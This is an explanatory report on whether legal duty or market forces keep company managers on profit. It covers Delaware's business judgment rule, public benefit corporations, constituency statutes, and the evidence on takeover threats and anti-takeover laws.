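# Market forces that push managers toward profit beyond legal duty

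## What are managers legally free to do, and what pushes them toward profit anyway?

Shareholders own a business corporation, in the sense that each share is a claim on the profit it pays out, but they do not run it. A board of directors holds legal authority over the business and hires and fires the chief executive and other senior managers, who make the daily decisions. Each American state writes its own company law, and Delaware's matters most because most big American companies have their legal home there. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter requires a corporation's business to be managed "by or under the direction of" its board, so shareholders cannot order managers to close a factory or raise a price.

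Shareholders elect the directors, normally at an annual meeting and with one vote per share, so someone with 30% of the shares casts 30% of the votes. In most years the board proposes one candidate for each seat, and nobody stands against them. A shareholder who dislikes what the chief executive is doing can sell their shares or try to elect directors who will appoint someone else.

Managers may want things that a company's owners do not. Some are selfish, such as a corporate jet, and others are public-spirited. Elhauge (2005), in *Sacrificing Corporate Profits in the Public Interest*, gives the example of a timber company whose managers leave a forest standing although clear-cutting it would be legal and profitable. Economists count both the jet and the standing forest as agency costs, meaning value that owners lose because the people acting for them have other interests. The timber company's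 choice is also mission spending, which is profit that a company knowingly gives up for an end other than shareholders' returns.

### What mission spending does to a share price

A share's price depends on the profit investors expect in the future. Investors pay less for money that arrives later, because money they have now can earn a return in the meantime. An investor who can earn 10% a year elsewhere will pay about 91 cents today for a dollar due in one year, and about 83 cents for a dollar due in two. The 10% is called the discount rate, and the value today of the same payment every year forever is the yearly payment divided by that rate.

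Take a company that can earn $1 billion a year indefinitely and pays all of it to shareholders. At a discount rate of 10%, it is worth $1 billion ÷ 0.10, or $10 billion. It has 100 million shares, so each is worth $100. If its managers give up $200 million a year for some public purpose, profit drops to $800 million, the company's value to $8 billion, and the share price to $80.

The managers give up the money year by year, but shareholders lose the whole $2 billion as soon as investors believe the policy will last. The loss falls on whoever held the shares when the news came out. People who buy afterwards still earn 10%, because they pay $80 for a share that brings in $8 a year, where before they would have paid $100 for one that brought in $10. Real companies grow, reinvest and run risks, which makes their value harder to calculate, but their share prices depend on expected profit in the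 same way.

### The business judgment rule

On paper, the directors of an ordinary Delaware company must seek to maximise its long-term value for shareholders and may serve other groups only as a means to that end, as the judge Nathan Cook of the Delaware Court of Chancery restated in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P* (2026). Scholars disagree about how firm this duty is. Some regard it as a default that companies can adjust by agreement and others as mandatory, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Delaware Chancery Weighs In on Maximizing Shareholder Value* (2024). Elhauge argues that managers have never had an enforceable duty to maximise profit. Rock (2024), in *Corporate Purpose*, takes a position between these, finding that the American Law Institute's new summary of corporate law gives directors much more discretion than a duty to maximise the stock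 price would.

In practice, a shareholder who sued over the missing $200 million would probably lose because of the business judgment rule. Under this rule, as the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains, courts will not second-guess a decision that directors made with due care and in good faith, even if it turns out badly, so long as a majority of them had no conflicting interest in it. Elhauge notes that only a financial interest counts as a conflict, so a director's devotion to a cause does not. Directors who want to spend on a mission therefore need only connect it to the company's long-run interest, and almost any such spending might one day bring in customers, keep staff loyal or hold off regulators. Donohue, in *Comment on Elhauge*, describes it as common ground that a well-advised manager can protect virtually any business decision by using the right words.

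Two old cases show how far courts will defer to managers. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), a shareholder of the company that owned the Chicago Cubs complained that it refused to install lights for night baseball, although every other team had done so to raise revenue. According to the complaint, Philip Wrigley, who held 80% of the shares, had admitted having no interest in whether lights would make money. The Illinois court dismissed the case. It reasoned that night games might harm the neighbourhood and that a worse neighbourhood might eventually hurt attendance, but it did not ask whether Wrigley had ever thought of this. In *Dodge v. Ford* (1919), which defenders of a strict duty like to cite, a Michigan court made the Ford Motor Company pay a larger dividend. But it let Henry Ford continue an expansion that it believed was partly philanthropic, because judges are not business experts.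 Elhauge thinks this deference is sensible because, even if lights would have made money for the Cubs, no court could say whether another relief pitcher would have made more.

Managers' freedom to sacrifice profit has a limit, but nobody has defined it precisely. Elhauge proposes that managers should not cut existing profit by more than 10%, a figure taken from the religious tithe and from the tax limit that courts have used as a guide for corporate donations. Applying it to ordinary business decisions is his own suggestion. The American Law Institute's older principles include an illustration in which giving up more than 25% of profit indefinitely, to keep workers employed, is unreasonable. The example company's 20% falls between the two. Its position would be safer if it had never earned the extra money, since Elhauge found no case that required managers to abandon a long-standing restraint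 in order to raise profit. Being candid about putting other aims ahead of profit can also hurt managers in court. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), decided after Elhauge wrote, a Delaware judge struck down a poison pill that the controlling owners of Craigslist had openly adopted to protect the site's public-service culture. A poison pill heavily dilutes the stake of any buyer who passes a set shareholding without the board's consent.

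### When the company is for sale

The main exception to this deference applies when directors sell control of the company. Under *Revlon*, a 1986 Delaware Supreme Court decision, they become "auctioneers charged with getting the best price for the stockholders". Courts also review the sale more strictly, asking whether the directors conducted it reasonably. Suppose the example company's board has decided to sell. One bidder offers $100 a share and plans to end the mission spending, while another offers $85 and promises to keep it. The directors of an ordinary company cannot choose the $85 bid for the sake of the mission.

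Elhauge explains the exception as a response to what economists call a last-period problem. Directors who are selling the company will not be running it next year, so they have no reason to worry about its customers, its share price or the next election. The law is stricter with them because those other pressures no longer constrain them. By contrast, Delaware courts have let directors who turn down a bid consider its effect on employees, creditors, customers and even the community.

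### Public benefit corporations

Since 2013 Delaware has also offered the public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company that names at least one public benefit in its founding document. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated benefit. They meet this duty if a decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

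Under these provisions, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, so the people the mission is meant to help have no claim. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. In a company listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. If the example company were a listed PBC, 20,000 of its 100 million shares would be enough. The form therefore does much more to permit directors to pursue a mission than to make them do so.

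Cook's July 2026 ruling on MPower Financing, a private PBC that lends to international students, was the first to address what a PBC's directors owe when control changes hands. Cook held that they have no duty simply to get the best price, because the statute requires them to balance stockholders' financial interests with other interests. He left open whether courts should still apply the closer scrutiny they usually give a sale, and dismissed the case under the statute's lenient test. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, read the ruling as significant protection for informed, disinterested boards.

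The events behind the ruling give less reason to hope that the legal form will protect a mission. By the shareholders' account, which the court had to accept at that stage, MPower's loan terms required it to hold at least $17 million in cash by the end of January 2025, and it had tried and failed to raise money from new shareholders. Two funds that already owned about a quarter of its shares, and had lent it nearly $109 million, offered rescue money on condition that they could convert their loans into shares. The eventual price was $2.25 a share, down from $15.50 in the previous funding round in 2021. Conversion would raise the funds' stake to almost 85%, and the deal let them appoint seven directors. MPower was pushed into these terms by its need for cash, not by any legal duty to maximise profit.

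### Four ways to act on managers

The law leaves the example company's managers a good deal of room to give up the $200 million. But the $20 gap in the share price gives other people reasons to respond, and markets give them four ways to do it: replace the managers, reward them for profit, refuse them money, or let rivals outgrow the company.

The most direct pressure on managers is the threat of being replaced. A bidder who buys most of the shares can elect a new board and end spending that reduces profit. An activist hedge fund, which buys a minority stake and campaigns for changes meant to raise the share price, can do something similar if enough other shareholders vote with it. These include index funds, which hold every share in a published list and are among the largest owners of most big American companies. *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (Strine, 2025), by a former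 chief justice of Delaware, argues that large investors now press managers to deliver immediate returns or lose their jobs, and that managers in technology and AI face the same pressure. This is an experienced insider's judgement, and Strine does not measure how strong the pressure is.

Pay and career prospects give managers a reason to pursue profit even when their jobs are safe. Boards pay senior executives largely in shares and share options, so an executive who lowers the share price loses money too. A manager known for giving up a lot of profit may also find it harder to get a better job elsewhere.

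Venture capital funds, lenders and buyers of newly issued shares put pressure on managers by refusing to provide money. This has little effect on a company that can pay for everything out of its own profits. But a company that spends more than it earns has to keep raising money, and whoever provides it can set conditions, as happened with MPower.

Competition pushes managers toward profit even if rivals have no opinion of them. When a company gives up $200 million a year in profit, a competitor that doesn't can put the money into better products or lower prices, and customers who know nothing about either company's mission may switch. If the competitor's advantage is large enough and lasts long enough, the company giving up profit shrinks.

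Elhauge expects these pressures to prevent excessive generosity but not all generosity, and according to figures he cites, the average company gave away only 1.0 to 1.3% of its income. The strength of each pressure depends partly on whether a company is public or private. Anyone can buy a public company's shares on a stock exchange, while a private company's shares belong to founders, employees and selected investors, often under agreements that restrict resale. A hostile bidder or an activist fund therefore usually cannot build a stake in a private company, and ordinary index funds do not hold its shares. Private companies still pay staff in shares and compete for customers. Many also depend heavily on a few investors, who can bargain for board seats and vetoes that a small shareholder in a public company could never get.

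### How researchers look for the effects

Managers rarely announce that they are giving up profit or say which pressure made them stop, so researchers must rely on indirect evidence, much of it from two methods.

An event study measures how much a share price moves when news arrives, minus the movement expected without the news. If the example company announces its mission spending and its shares fall 19% on a day when similar shares rise 1%, the estimated effect is a fall of 20%. The method works best when the news is a surprise. If investors had already thought the announcement had a 50% chance of happening, the shares would have traded at about $90 beforehand, and the drop to $80 would reflect only half of the true cost. The estimate also depends on investors' beliefs about future profit, which may be wrong.

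A natural experiment uses an outside change that alters the pressure on some companies but not others. Suppose one state passes a law that makes takeovers harder and its neighbour does not. Researchers can compare how profits, wages or investment changed in the two groups of companies, and attribute the difference to the law. If profit margins fell by one percentage point where the law applied and rose by half a point elsewhere, the estimated effect of the law is a fall of one and a half points. This assumes that margins in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. The assumption fails if, for instance, the companies that lobbied for the law were already in trouble.

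## Is it pressure or law that keeps managers on profit?

Outsiders can rarely tell why managers turn down a costly public purpose. Suppose the chief executive of the example company considers giving up the $200 million a year and decides against it. The chief executive may think the duty to shareholders forbids it, fear what will happen when the share price drops to $80, or simply believe a company should make as much money as it can. Each reason leads to the same decision, so the fact that most companies pursue profit does not show why their managers choose it.

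A better test is to look at companies whose directors may lawfully put other people's interests ahead of shareholders', but whose shares, executive pay and elections work as they do anywhere else. If those directors still pursue the highest return, legal duty can't explain it. More than thirty American states have passed laws that create roughly this situation.

### Company sales under constituency statutes

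State laws called constituency statutes let directors consider employees, customers and usually suppliers when they decide whether to sell a company, and many add creditors and local communities. Most date from the 1980s and early 1990s, when unions and managers both feared hostile takeovers, in which a buyer takes control of a company against its board's wishes. Iowa's statute allows directors to conclude that these groups' interests outweigh a financial benefit to shareholders. None explains how to weigh one group against another, and none now requires directors to help any of them.

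Delaware has no such statute. If the example company were for sale, a board under Iowa law could take the $85 bid that keeps the mission spending, but an ordinary Delaware board would have to take the $100 bid.

*For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita, 2021) examined whether boards use this freedom when they sell public companies to private equity firms. These firms buy whole companies, usually with a great deal of borrowed money, and give the managers strong incentives to raise financial returns. Workers have reason to worry about such buyers. According to research cited in the paper, employment at public companies falls by 13% in the two years after a private equity buyout, relative to comparable firms. A board that cared about its workers would therefore want some written promises from the buyer.

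One study covered 110 company sales between 2000 and 2019 that were worth at least $50 million and fell under a constituency statute. The companies were incorporated in 17 states. The study drew on each sale agreement and the documents shareholders received before voting.

The boards bargained seriously over price. Half of the negotiations lasted more than 172 days, and in 78% of the sales the company got the buyer to improve its offer. Shareholders received a median premium of 25% over the earlier share price. Each company's top executives together gained a median of $13 million on their own shares and a median of $8 million from other payments, such as severance and cashed-out options.

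Other groups got very little. In 97% of the sales, the agreement put no limit on layoffs. About two-thirds of the agreements promised to maintain pay and benefits for workers the buyer kept, but typically for only a year. Suppliers, creditors and the environment got no protection in any of the 110 sales, and customers got one promise, about privacy. In 8% of the sales, the buyer pledged not to move the headquarters. Even these promises were weak, because 94% of the agreements denied employees and other outsiders any right to enforce them.

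The sale of the food company Heinz included more of these promises than most sales do. The buyer pledged to keep the headquarters in place and continue local investment or giving. Two months after the sale closed, the company announced 600 job cuts in the United States and Canada, 350 of them in its home city of Pittsburgh. Heinz's executives made about $214 million on their shares and $179 million in other payments.

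### Could the law still explain these sales?

Even in the 58 sales that took place in states whose courts had expressly rejected Delaware's *Revlon* rule, 95% of agreements put no limit on layoffs. This makes it less likely that directors omitted such limits because they feared a judge would follow *Revlon* despite the statutes and require them to get the highest price.

Directors might also have feared that shareholders would vote down a lower price. Bebchuk and colleagues identified 30 sales in which the premium was above 25% and holders of more than 70% of all shares voted in favour, which suggests that the boards had some room to trade price for protection. Only two of these boards obtained anything for groups other than shareholders. One got a loose pledge to keep the headquarters in place for a year, and the other got a promise to keep 25 particular employees.

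The study does not compare these sales with similar ones in states without a constituency statute. It argues that the comparison is unnecessary, because a statute can't have won much for workers if workers got almost nothing. That is convincing for written promises, but workers can also be protected in ways that a sale agreement does not record.

A buyer might, for instance, assure the board privately that a plant will stay open. The authors doubt such assurances are worth much, since many directors who heard them will soon leave, and any who stay will work for the buyer. They also checked the ten largest sales and found that six were followed by layoffs, a relocated headquarters or both. This is only a rough check, because some of those companies might have cut jobs without a sale.

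A board could also protect workers by refusing to sell, which would leave no agreement to study. The authors find it implausible that many boards did this, because a board worried about layoffs could accept the bid on condition that the buyer limits them, which would benefit everyone. But that only works if the purchase is still profitable with the condition attached. If most of the buyer's profit would come from cutting jobs, the board has to choose between the sale and the workers. A sample of completed sales can't show how often boards chose the workers.

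The study is strong evidence that boards don't bargain for other groups just because the law permits it. It is weaker evidence about market pressure in general, because a sale frees directors from most of the usual pressures, as Elhauge pointed out, and leaves mostly their own financial interests to influence them. A chief executive with 500,000 shares would lose $7.5 million by accepting the $85 bid instead of the $100 one. In an ordinary year, the same executive would gain less from disappointing the workers and would still need them afterwards.

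### The argument from incentives

Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020), in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, argue that directors and executives behave this way not only when they sell. In their account, executives' pay, their job prospects and the threat of a takeover all reward a higher share price, and nothing comparable rewards them for helping workers or communities. Managers therefore have reason to treat other groups well only to the extent that it benefits shareholders.

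Suppose a company has already raised wages enough to attract and keep good workers, and has money left after funding all its investments. If it cuts its dividend to raise wages again, the workers gain and the shareholders lose. Bebchuk and Tallarita think companies face choices like this all the time. Only the second raise would count as mission spending, since the first pays for itself.

Colin Mayer, an Oxford management scholar, objects in *Shareholderism versus Stakeholderism* that boards make difficult trade-offs under any system and that judging them is basic to a director's work. This fairly answers the complaint that directors couldn't balance so many interests, but it doesn't give directors a reason to want to balance them.

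### The Business Roundtable's promise

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, published a statement committing its signatories, initially 181 chief executives, to deliver value to employees, customers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Bebchuk and Tallarita surveyed the companies and found that the chief executives had generally not asked their boards to approve signing, and took this as a sign that nobody expected much to change. Board Agenda's *US stakeholderism study finds evidence in short supply* (2020) reports that the two accept that some chief executives may have thought they were already treating these groups well.

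Two years later, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, reviewed more than 600 documents from the 128 American public companies that had signed. Of these companies, 105 had updated their governance guidelines, the board's written account of how it runs the company. Only nine had changed what the guidelines said about the company's purpose, and 57 had kept wording that put shareholders first. Shareholders of 26 companies submitted proposals about carrying out the statement. All 26 opposed them, and most said signing had not committed them to any change. No company tied its directors' pay to how it treated anyone other than shareholders.

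This is good evidence that the signatories did not mean to change how they governed themselves, but it can't show whether law or market pressure was the reason. Dammann and Lawrence (2024) note in *CEOs’ Endorsements of Stakeholder Values* that almost 70% of the American public companies that signed are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts put shareholders first. A Delaware company's lawyers would probably advise it to keep that wording whatever its chief executive believed.

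Dammann and Lawrence studied conduct instead of documents and reached a more favourable view. Companies that signed were slightly more likely than others to leave Russia after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. They already had better ratings for their treatment of employees and communities in 2019, and signing predicted further improvement in both. Dammann and Lawrence interpret signing as a sign that a chief executive thinks treating people well eventually benefits shareholders, and they do not conclude that these companies were sacrificing profit. Investors also seem not to have expected a sacrifice, since the signatories' shares outperformed other companies' on the day of the announcement, although Dammann and Lawrence warn that this result is fragile.

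### Evidence that the statutes did change something

Legal permission appears to affect how companies behave. Flammer and Kacperczyk (2016) used the staggered passage of state constituency statutes as a natural experiment, and estimated that the statutes led companies to produce more patents and that later patents cited each of them more often as a result. Citations per patent rose by at least 6.3%, according to MIT News. Kacperczyk's explanation is that people take more risks when they are less likely to lose their jobs over a failure.

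Other studies have also found effects. *Stakeholder Orientation and Accounting Conservatism* (Radhakrishnan, Wang and Wang, 2017) found that companies' accounts became less conservative, which broadly means that companies became less inclined to report bad news sooner than good. *Stakeholder Orientation and Investment Efficiency* (Bouslah, Liñares-Zegarra and Marhfor, 2025) found that companies invested less efficiently after the statutes passed, mainly in knowledge and other intangible assets. This is compatible with the rise in patents, because a company can produce more inventions by spending more on research than the inventions earn back. If that happened, managers did give up some profit, though perhaps because discipline loosened rather than to benefit anyone.

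These results are the best evidence here that law matters, but they don't show how it matters. A constituency statute both permits directors to consider workers' interests and gives them a lawful reason to turn away a hostile bidder. Many states passed other laws against takeovers in the same period. Managers may have invested more in research because they felt free to look after their staff, or because they no longer feared losing their own jobs to a bidder, which would be an effect of weaker market pressure. Romito, Vurro and Benassi also argue, in *The impact of stakeholder orientation on innovation*, that a statute covering a whole state can't show which companies became more attentive to other groups, or to which groups.

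More patents are also different from a written limit on layoffs, because an invention may eventually make shareholders richer. A company can therefore become more innovative without giving anything up. The statutes may well have encouraged longer-term investment and still done nothing for workers when a company was sold.

### Do managers simply believe in profit?

If managers had learned to see profit as the purpose of their job, they would pursue it without law or pressure. The legal scholar Lynn Stout writes that by the end of the twentieth century, most scholars, regulators and business leaders accepted without question that a company's only proper goal was to maximise shareholders' wealth. In 1997 the Business Roundtable described the duty to stockholders as "paramount". A manager who trained in those years might hold out for $100 a share even if they owned no shares and had no fear of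 being taken to court.

The belief could also be a mistake about the law. When states began passing constituency statutes, a committee of the American Bar Association urged directors to read them as allowing help to other groups only where shareholders also benefit. A board that took this advice would have bargained much as the boards in the 110 sales did. Bebchuk and colleagues found similar results in states whose statutes expressly deny shareholders priority, which makes a misreading less likely. However, lawyers used to Delaware's rules may have given the same advice everywhere.

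The 16 sales from 2017 to 2019 offer a separate test of the influence of professional norms, because executives were talking a great deal then about their duties to society. Workers and communities did no better in these sales. But 16 is a small number, and executives can change how they talk without changing what they believe.

The payments executives negotiated for themselves are more telling. In 42% of the sales, the company changed its executives' existing pay arrangements in connection with the deal. A sincere belief in shareholders' interests would explain why executives pushed for a high price, but not why they also pushed for larger payments to themselves. Self-interest explains both, though the study did not examine whether the payments came at shareholders' expense.

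Managers' own accounts of their work don't suggest that they believe only in profit either. In *The False Dichotomy of Corporate Governance Platitudes*, Lipshaw (2020) surveys chief executives' 2017 letters to shareholders and companies' responses to Covid-19 in 2020, and argues that managers regularly make commitments to several competing groups. The letters are partly public relations, so they are weak evidence of what managers would do when those groups' interests conflict.

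Managers' belief in profit is also hard to separate from pressure, because pressure may help produce that belief. Directors who answer to shareholders are likely to promote people who care about profit, and a manager who has won promotions that way for twenty years may pursue profit without further pressure. A better test would compare companies whose owners can ignore the share price with companies whose owners can't, since managers at both may have had similar training.

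## How does the threat of a takeover discipline managers?

A company whose shares trade at $80 when they could be worth $100 gives an outsider a reason to buy it. Manne (1965), in *Mergers and the Market for Corporate Control*, argued that the threat of such a purchase keeps managers in line. His premise, reprinted in *The Economic Nature of the Firm* (2009), was that a company's share price closely follows how efficiently its managers run it. A low price therefore attracts people who think they could run the company better. Reason's *In Defense of the Corporate Coup* explains that they will pay more than the market price for control because they expect to profit on the shares they buy.

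Suppose a bidder makes a public offer to buy the example company's shares directly from their holders at $95 each, which is called a tender offer. Everyone sells, and the bidder pays $9.5 billion. It then elects a new board, which replaces the managers and ends the mission spending, so the company is worth $10 billion again. The bidder gains $500 million before paying for lawyers, bankers and interest, and the former shareholders gain $1.5 billion.

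Managers who foresee a takeover bid can raise the share price themselves. David Skeel, a law professor, counts this as a separate benefit of takeovers, since the prospect of a bid can influence managers even if none arrives. In the example, managers could cut mission spending without ending it. Every $10 million of yearly spending on the mission takes $1 off the share price. If a bidder has to offer $15 more than the market price, spending $150 million a year puts the shares at $85 and the bid at $100, which leaves the bidder no profit. The threat therefore caps mission spending at about $150 million a year, and anything that makes bidding more expensive raises the cap.

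The threat also depends on managers wanting to keep their jobs. Executives have less to fear from a bidder if they collect millions of dollars when their company is sold, as those in Bebchuk and colleagues' sample typically did.

### Why shareholders may hold out

In *Takeover Bids, the Free-Rider Problem, and the Theory of the Corporation*, however, Grossman and Hart (1980) showed that managers who neglect shareholders' interests may be safe from a takeover if the company has many small shareholders, because those shareholders can take most of the bidder's profit.

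A shareholder who owns 100 of the company's 100 million shares and expects the $95 bid to succeed can sell for $95 a share or keep shares that will be worth $100 once the new managers end the mission spending. Such a small holding will not decide whether the bid succeeds, so the shareholder does better to keep it. But if every shareholder reasons this way, nobody sells and the bid fails. The bidder can win only by offering the full $100, which leaves no gain to cover the cost of the bid.

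Takeovers do happen, so bidders must have ways around this. One is to buy some shares before announcing a bid. American law lets a buyer acquire up to 5% of a listed company without disclosing it, so the bidder could buy 5 million shares at about $80. Even if it then paid $100 for all the rest, it would make $20 on each of the first 5 million, or $100 million.

Uncertainty about whether a bid will succeed also helps the bidder. *Takeover Bids below the Expected Value of Minority Shares* shows that Grossman and Hart's result need not hold under this uncertainty. Suppose the bidder promises to pay $95 for any shares it receives, whether or not the bid succeeds. A shareholder who keeps their shares will have $100 a share if the bid succeeds and $80 if it fails. A shareholder who thinks success and failure are equally likely expects $90 a share from waiting, so should sell. Only shareholders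 who put the chance of success above 75% should hold out.

Grossman and Hart studied another remedy, in which founders write rules into a company's charter that exclude holdouts from part of the gain. If shareholders who refuse a $95 offer can expect only $85 once the bidder takes over, the offer looks attractive.

### Why shareholders who value the mission may still sell

Rules like these make takeovers easier, but they also put pressure on shareholders who would prefer to keep the mission. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, call the result "amoral drift". In their model, a bidder that cares only about money offers to buy any shares at, say, $95, and announces that if it gets more than half of them it will force out the remaining holders at a lower price, say $85. A shareholder who expects the bid to fail should sell at $95 and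 buy back at $80. A shareholder who expects it to succeed should also sell, because waiting brings only $85.

Each shareholder in this model gives some weight, λ, to the harm a company does to other people, from 0 for someone who ignores it to 1 for someone who counts it in full. Suppose the mission spending prevents harm worth $2.5 billion, or $25 a share. A shareholder voting on whether to keep the spending compares $20 of lost value per share with λ × $25, and votes to keep it if λ is above 0.8.

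A shareholder who would vote against a takeover will still sell to the bidder. A vote matters only when it decides the result, so Hart and Zingales assume that people vote as if they were responsible for the outcome. Selling 100 shares almost certainly won't decide whether the bid succeeds, so the seller feels no responsibility and just compares prices. The bid can therefore succeed even if most shareholders would have voted against it.

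In the model, nobody buys a profit-maximising company to add mission spending. A buyer who did would have to pay at least $100 a share for shares that would then be worth $80, a loss of $2 billion. Takeovers therefore push companies only toward profit, while a vote can push them either way.

The conclusion depends on people feeling responsible only for their own decisions. Hart and Zingales also consider shareholders who follow Kant's principle of acting as they would want everyone to act. Such a shareholder would weigh the $15 premium against λ × $25 and refuse to sell if λ was above 0.6. The conclusion also requires a mission that shareholders could not carry out equally well with their own money. If the company simply gave $200 million a year to charity, shareholders could take the money as dividends and donate it themselves, and nobody in the model would vote to keep the spending.

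The model also depends on there being many small shareholders, a low price for those who wait, and no vote before the takeover. American law has largely removed the last two conditions. Delaware's courts have made it hard to force out remaining shareholders for much less than the original offer, and poison pills in effect make a bidder win a vote first. Hart and Zingales think some drift may remain because boards and fund managers mistakenly believe they have a duty to maximise share value.

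### How boards gained the power to refuse

Cain, McKeon and Davidoff Solomon found in *Do Takeover Laws Matter?* (2014) that 40% of completed takeovers of American public companies were hostile in 1967, compared with about 5% in 2013. The risk to any single company was small even in the peak year, 1973, when hostile bidders took over about one company in 200. From 1995 to 2013 the rate never rose much above one in 1,000.

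The poison pill gave boards their strongest defence. Suppose the example company's board adopts a pill with a threshold of 15%, and a bidder buys 15 million shares anyway. Each of the other 85 million shares now carries a right to buy two new shares, worth $160 on the market, for $80. Their holders pay the company $6.8 billion and receive 170 million new shares. The company is now worth $14.8 billion but has 270 million shares, so each is worth about $55. The bidder's stake has shrunk from 15% to less than 6%, and shares that cost it at least $1.2 billion are worth about $820 million.

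*The Law and Finance of Anti-Takeover Statutes* (Catan and Kahan, 2014) reports that nobody had ever acquired a company with this kind of poison pill in place. A board can adopt one at short notice without asking shareholders, so a company without one is almost as well protected.

Delaware's Supreme Court made this possible. It upheld an early form of pill in *Moran v. Household* (1985). In *Unocal*, the same year, it let a board make an offer to every shareholder except the hostile bidder, and modern pills exclude the hostile bidder in the same way. Two lower-court decisions in 1988 held that a board could use a pill only to gain time for a better deal. In *Paramount v. Time* (1989), the Supreme Court criticised those decisions and sided with boards that want to refuse a bid indefinitely, which lawyers call the "just say no" defence. The *Revlon* duty does not bind a board that refuses to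 sell.

A bidder can still defeat a pill through a proxy contest, by persuading shareholders to elect directors who will remove it. If every director stands for election each year, the bidder can do this at one annual meeting. On a staggered board, usually only a third stand each year, so the bidder has to win at two. Airgas, an industrial gas company, used a pill and a staggered board against its rival Air Products, which won three board seats in 2010 but needed another election to gain control. In 2011 a Delaware judge let Airgas keep its pill against a cash offer of $70 a share, and Air Products gave up. Airgas agreed in 2015 to sell itself to a different buyer for $143 a share, so a board that refuses a bid is not always failing its shareholders.

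### What managers did when states made takeovers harder

If the threat of a takeover restrains managers, they should behave differently when the threat weakens. *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) tested this using business combination laws, which 30 states passed between 1985 and 1991. If a bidder builds a large stake without the board's prior approval, these laws stop it from merging with the company or selling its assets for three to five years. Many bidders in the 1980s borrowed heavily and planned to repay the debt by selling parts of the company, so the laws looked like a serious obstacle.

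Bertrand and Mullainathan followed American factories from 1976 to 1995. A state's anti-takeover law covers the companies incorporated there, wherever their factories are, so the study could compare two factories in New York, one owned by a Delaware company and the other by a California company. When Delaware passed its law in 1988, only the Delaware company gained protection from takeovers, although both factories faced the same local economy.

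At protected companies, wages rose by about 1% for factory workers and by about 4% in head offices and other administrative sites. Managers closed or sold fewer old factories, but they also opened or bought fewer new ones. Both annual rates fell by about two percentage points, from averages of about 9% for closures and sales and 6.5% for openings and purchases. The companies' overall size did not change noticeably. Their factories fell by about one place in a productivity ranking out of 100, and their return on capital fell by 0.8 percentage points, compared with an average of 21%.

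Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that most managers who are safe from takeover prefer a quiet life to a bigger company. Closing a factory means confronting a union, opening one takes a lot of work, and higher wages help avoid conflict with workers. If the example company's profit fell in the same proportion as the return on capital, it would earn about $40 million a year less, a much smaller amount than the $200 million it spends on its mission. Apart from paying higher wages, little of what these managers did seems to serve a public purpose.

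The wage results also bear on an objection to takeovers. In *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers* (1988), economists Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers argued that a bidder can profit by breaking unwritten promises that earlier managers made to employees. Suppose the example company's $200 million is extra pay for older workers, who accepted low wages when they were young because managers promised to make up for it. A bidder who cancels the extra pay raises the company's value by the same $2 billion, but all of that gain comes from the workers, and the company produces no more than before. Younger workers may then stop trusting such promises and put less effort into skills useful only to that employer. Bertrand and Mullainathan cite an estimate by Joshua Rosett that lower wages account for a substantial part of the gains from takeovers.

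Their own results count against part of this objection. Productivity fell after the laws passed, and it fell most two years or more after a law took effect. It should have risen if protection from takeovers had made workers more trusting and therefore more productive. But this does not show how much of a typical bidder's gain comes from better management and how much from workers' pay.

### Did the state laws change the threat at all?

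The findings surprised corporate lawyers, who generally thought these laws made no difference. Catan and Kahan argue that a poison pill already stops a bidder from building a large stake, so a law restricting what large shareholders may do adds almost no protection. They found seven hostile bids in which the board could not use a pill but was covered by such a law. The law did not stop the bidder in any of them.

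Catan and Kahan also found that researchers had made errors in recording the laws and had not allowed for managers who owned large blocks of their company's shares. When they corrected three studies for such problems, the apparent effects of the laws disappeared. Those studies concerned managers' shareholdings, company borrowing and bond prices, and Catan and Kahan did not re-run Bertrand and Mullainathan's work on wages and factories.

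Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, reached a similar but milder verdict. They found that the conclusions of nine earlier studies changed substantially after accounting for companies' other defences, other state laws and important court decisions. Thirty-eight states had an older, very strong kind of takeover law until the US Supreme Court effectively invalidated such laws in 1982, so a comparison that begins in 1976 treats some of the best-protected years as unprotected. Bertrand and Mullainathan got similar results when they repeated their main tests using only data from 1987 onwards, so their findings do not depend entirely on those years. But that leaves very few years of data from before most of the newer laws passed.

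Companies that lobbied for a law are another problem, because they probably expected a bid and may have been changing for other reasons. In a draft of the same paper, Karpoff and Wittry (2015) found that the laws' effects on five of seven financial measures came mainly from companies that had lobbied. Among companies that already had their own defences, they found no significant effect on any of the seven. They still think state laws can be useful evidence if researchers control for these factors.

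Cain, McKeon and Davidoff Solomon (2017) examined whether the laws reduced hostile takeovers and found that business combination laws and laws endorsing poison pills had no discernible effect. Fair price laws, which set a minimum price for shareholders who do not sell at first, did reduce hostile takeovers, perhaps because they target the two-price offer on which amoral drift depends. The result for business combination laws is not very secure, because a 2014 draft of the study found a significant fall in successful hostile bids after states passed them. Companies with more legal protection from takeovers overall were worth less, as Manne would have predicted, but got higher premiums when someone bid for them.

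*State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much* (Baker, 2023) applied newer statistical methods to the earlier research and found little evidence that the laws changed what companies did. The usual method partly compares companies in states that have just passed a law with companies in states that passed one earlier. If a law's effects grow over the years, as the effects Bertrand and Mullainathan found seemed to, companies in the earlier states are still changing and make a poor comparison. Other studies, including *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?* (Giroud and Mueller, 2010), find effects only where competition is weak.

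These criticisms make the quiet-life findings weak evidence for how strongly takeovers discipline managers. They do not refute Manne, because a law that left the threat of a takeover unchanged cannot show how managers respond when the threat changes.

### Twitter's board and a high offer

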